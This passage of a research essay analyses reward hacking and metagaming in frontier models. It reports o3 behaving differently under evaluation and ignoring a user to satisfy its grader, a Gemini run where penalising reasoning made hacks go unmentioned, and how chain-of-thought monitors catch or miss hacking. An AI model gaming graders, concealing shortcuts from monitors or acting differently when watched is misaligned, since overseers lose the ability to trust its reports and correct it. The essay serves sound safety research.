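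Between the end of capability training and the release of o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the test where a high score would block deployment, both rose, metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether safety training taught o3 to behave well in the log test for good reasons or only to stop writing its metagaming down.

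### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Training can produce the worse of those two outcomes. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, using the example of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage that Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

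During the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, but words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have concluded that it was hacking less. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because signs of hacking are not a direct count of hacks, but it suggests that the model mostly changed how it wrote about its shortcuts and also added new ones it didn't mention.

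This is unsurprising given the update rule. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt at the same hard task earns 0.3 on average, and mentioning the shortcut reduces the reward by 0.5. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 0.5, and one it doesn't mention earns 1. Training favours both over honest work, and favours the unmentioned shortcut most. Concealment becomes more common because it earns more reward, even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything.

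In a comparable run where the thoughts were hidden from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though both findings come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

The result weakens inferences from what a transcript omits much more than inferences from what it contains. If a model writes that it is choosing an answer to please its grader, that is still some evidence about what it is doing, even though "reward" can mean several things. If the transcript mentions no such motive, the model may not have one, or training may have removed the mention but not the motive. A reader can't tell which without knowing what the grader could see during training.

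Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders could also read the models' reasoning in some of OpenAI's training runs, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake, including with Mythos. OpenAI argued that its models' reasoning remained a usable guide to their behaviour, and the reviewer mostly agrees. The damage may depend on how the grader uses the reasoning. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so it directly discouraged mentioning them, whereas a grader that can merely see the reasoning might hardly respond to it.

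Written reasoning is still useful for catching misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier paper from OpenAI, describes a frontier model whose reasoning commonly included explicit plans to subvert a task. A second model that read this reasoning was much better at detecting reward hacking than one given only the actions and outputs. However, detecting a hack is easier than explaining it, because the monitor can look for a stated plan without determining why the model adopted it.

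Young (2026) tested how honestly models' reasoning reports what influenced their answers, using 10,276 reasoning traces from 12 open models whose answers had been influenced by a planted hint. Three automatic methods for judging whether a trace acknowledged the hint gave different rates, and Young concludes that such rates are not an objective property of a model.

### From cases to rates

Højmark and colleagues print several transcripts from o3's training. In one, the user asks for an odd number, but information attached to the request reveals that the grader rewards even numbers, and the model decides to ignore the user. This is close to what Turner would require of a reward optimiser, since the model gives up the task for the reward. Højmark and colleagues rightly label the transcripts as cherry-picked, since they prove only that a model has reasoned this way at least once.

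Published records of a behaviour don't show how often it occurs. Suppose a developer searches a million transcripts for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000. It will find about ten examples, enough to fill several pages of a report, and those pages would look the same if the behaviour occurred once in ten. Records can also understate a behaviour, because companies choose what to publish and can only report what they notice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

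The best available figures for metagaming in ordinary use are very low. In samples of recent traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. The released o3 metagamed in 58.3% of samples on an impossible coding task. These figures come from different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the setting alone. The figures for ordinary use also omit any metagaming that the automatic filter missed or that the model didn't write down. Still, the rate on a tempting test is a poor estimate of the rate in everyday work.

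Incident reports are even more selective, because people write them only when something unusual happens. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and concluded in August 2026 that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. An agent would have reason to do this if it wanted a high score as an end in itself, if it needed the score for some other purpose, or if it was unsure what its task required.

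Rates of cheating are easier to compare than motives if the evaluator uses the same tasks and methods each time. Højmark and colleagues note that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. More recently, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is welcome whatever its cause, but a reward-seeker would also cheat less if its graders had become better at catching it.
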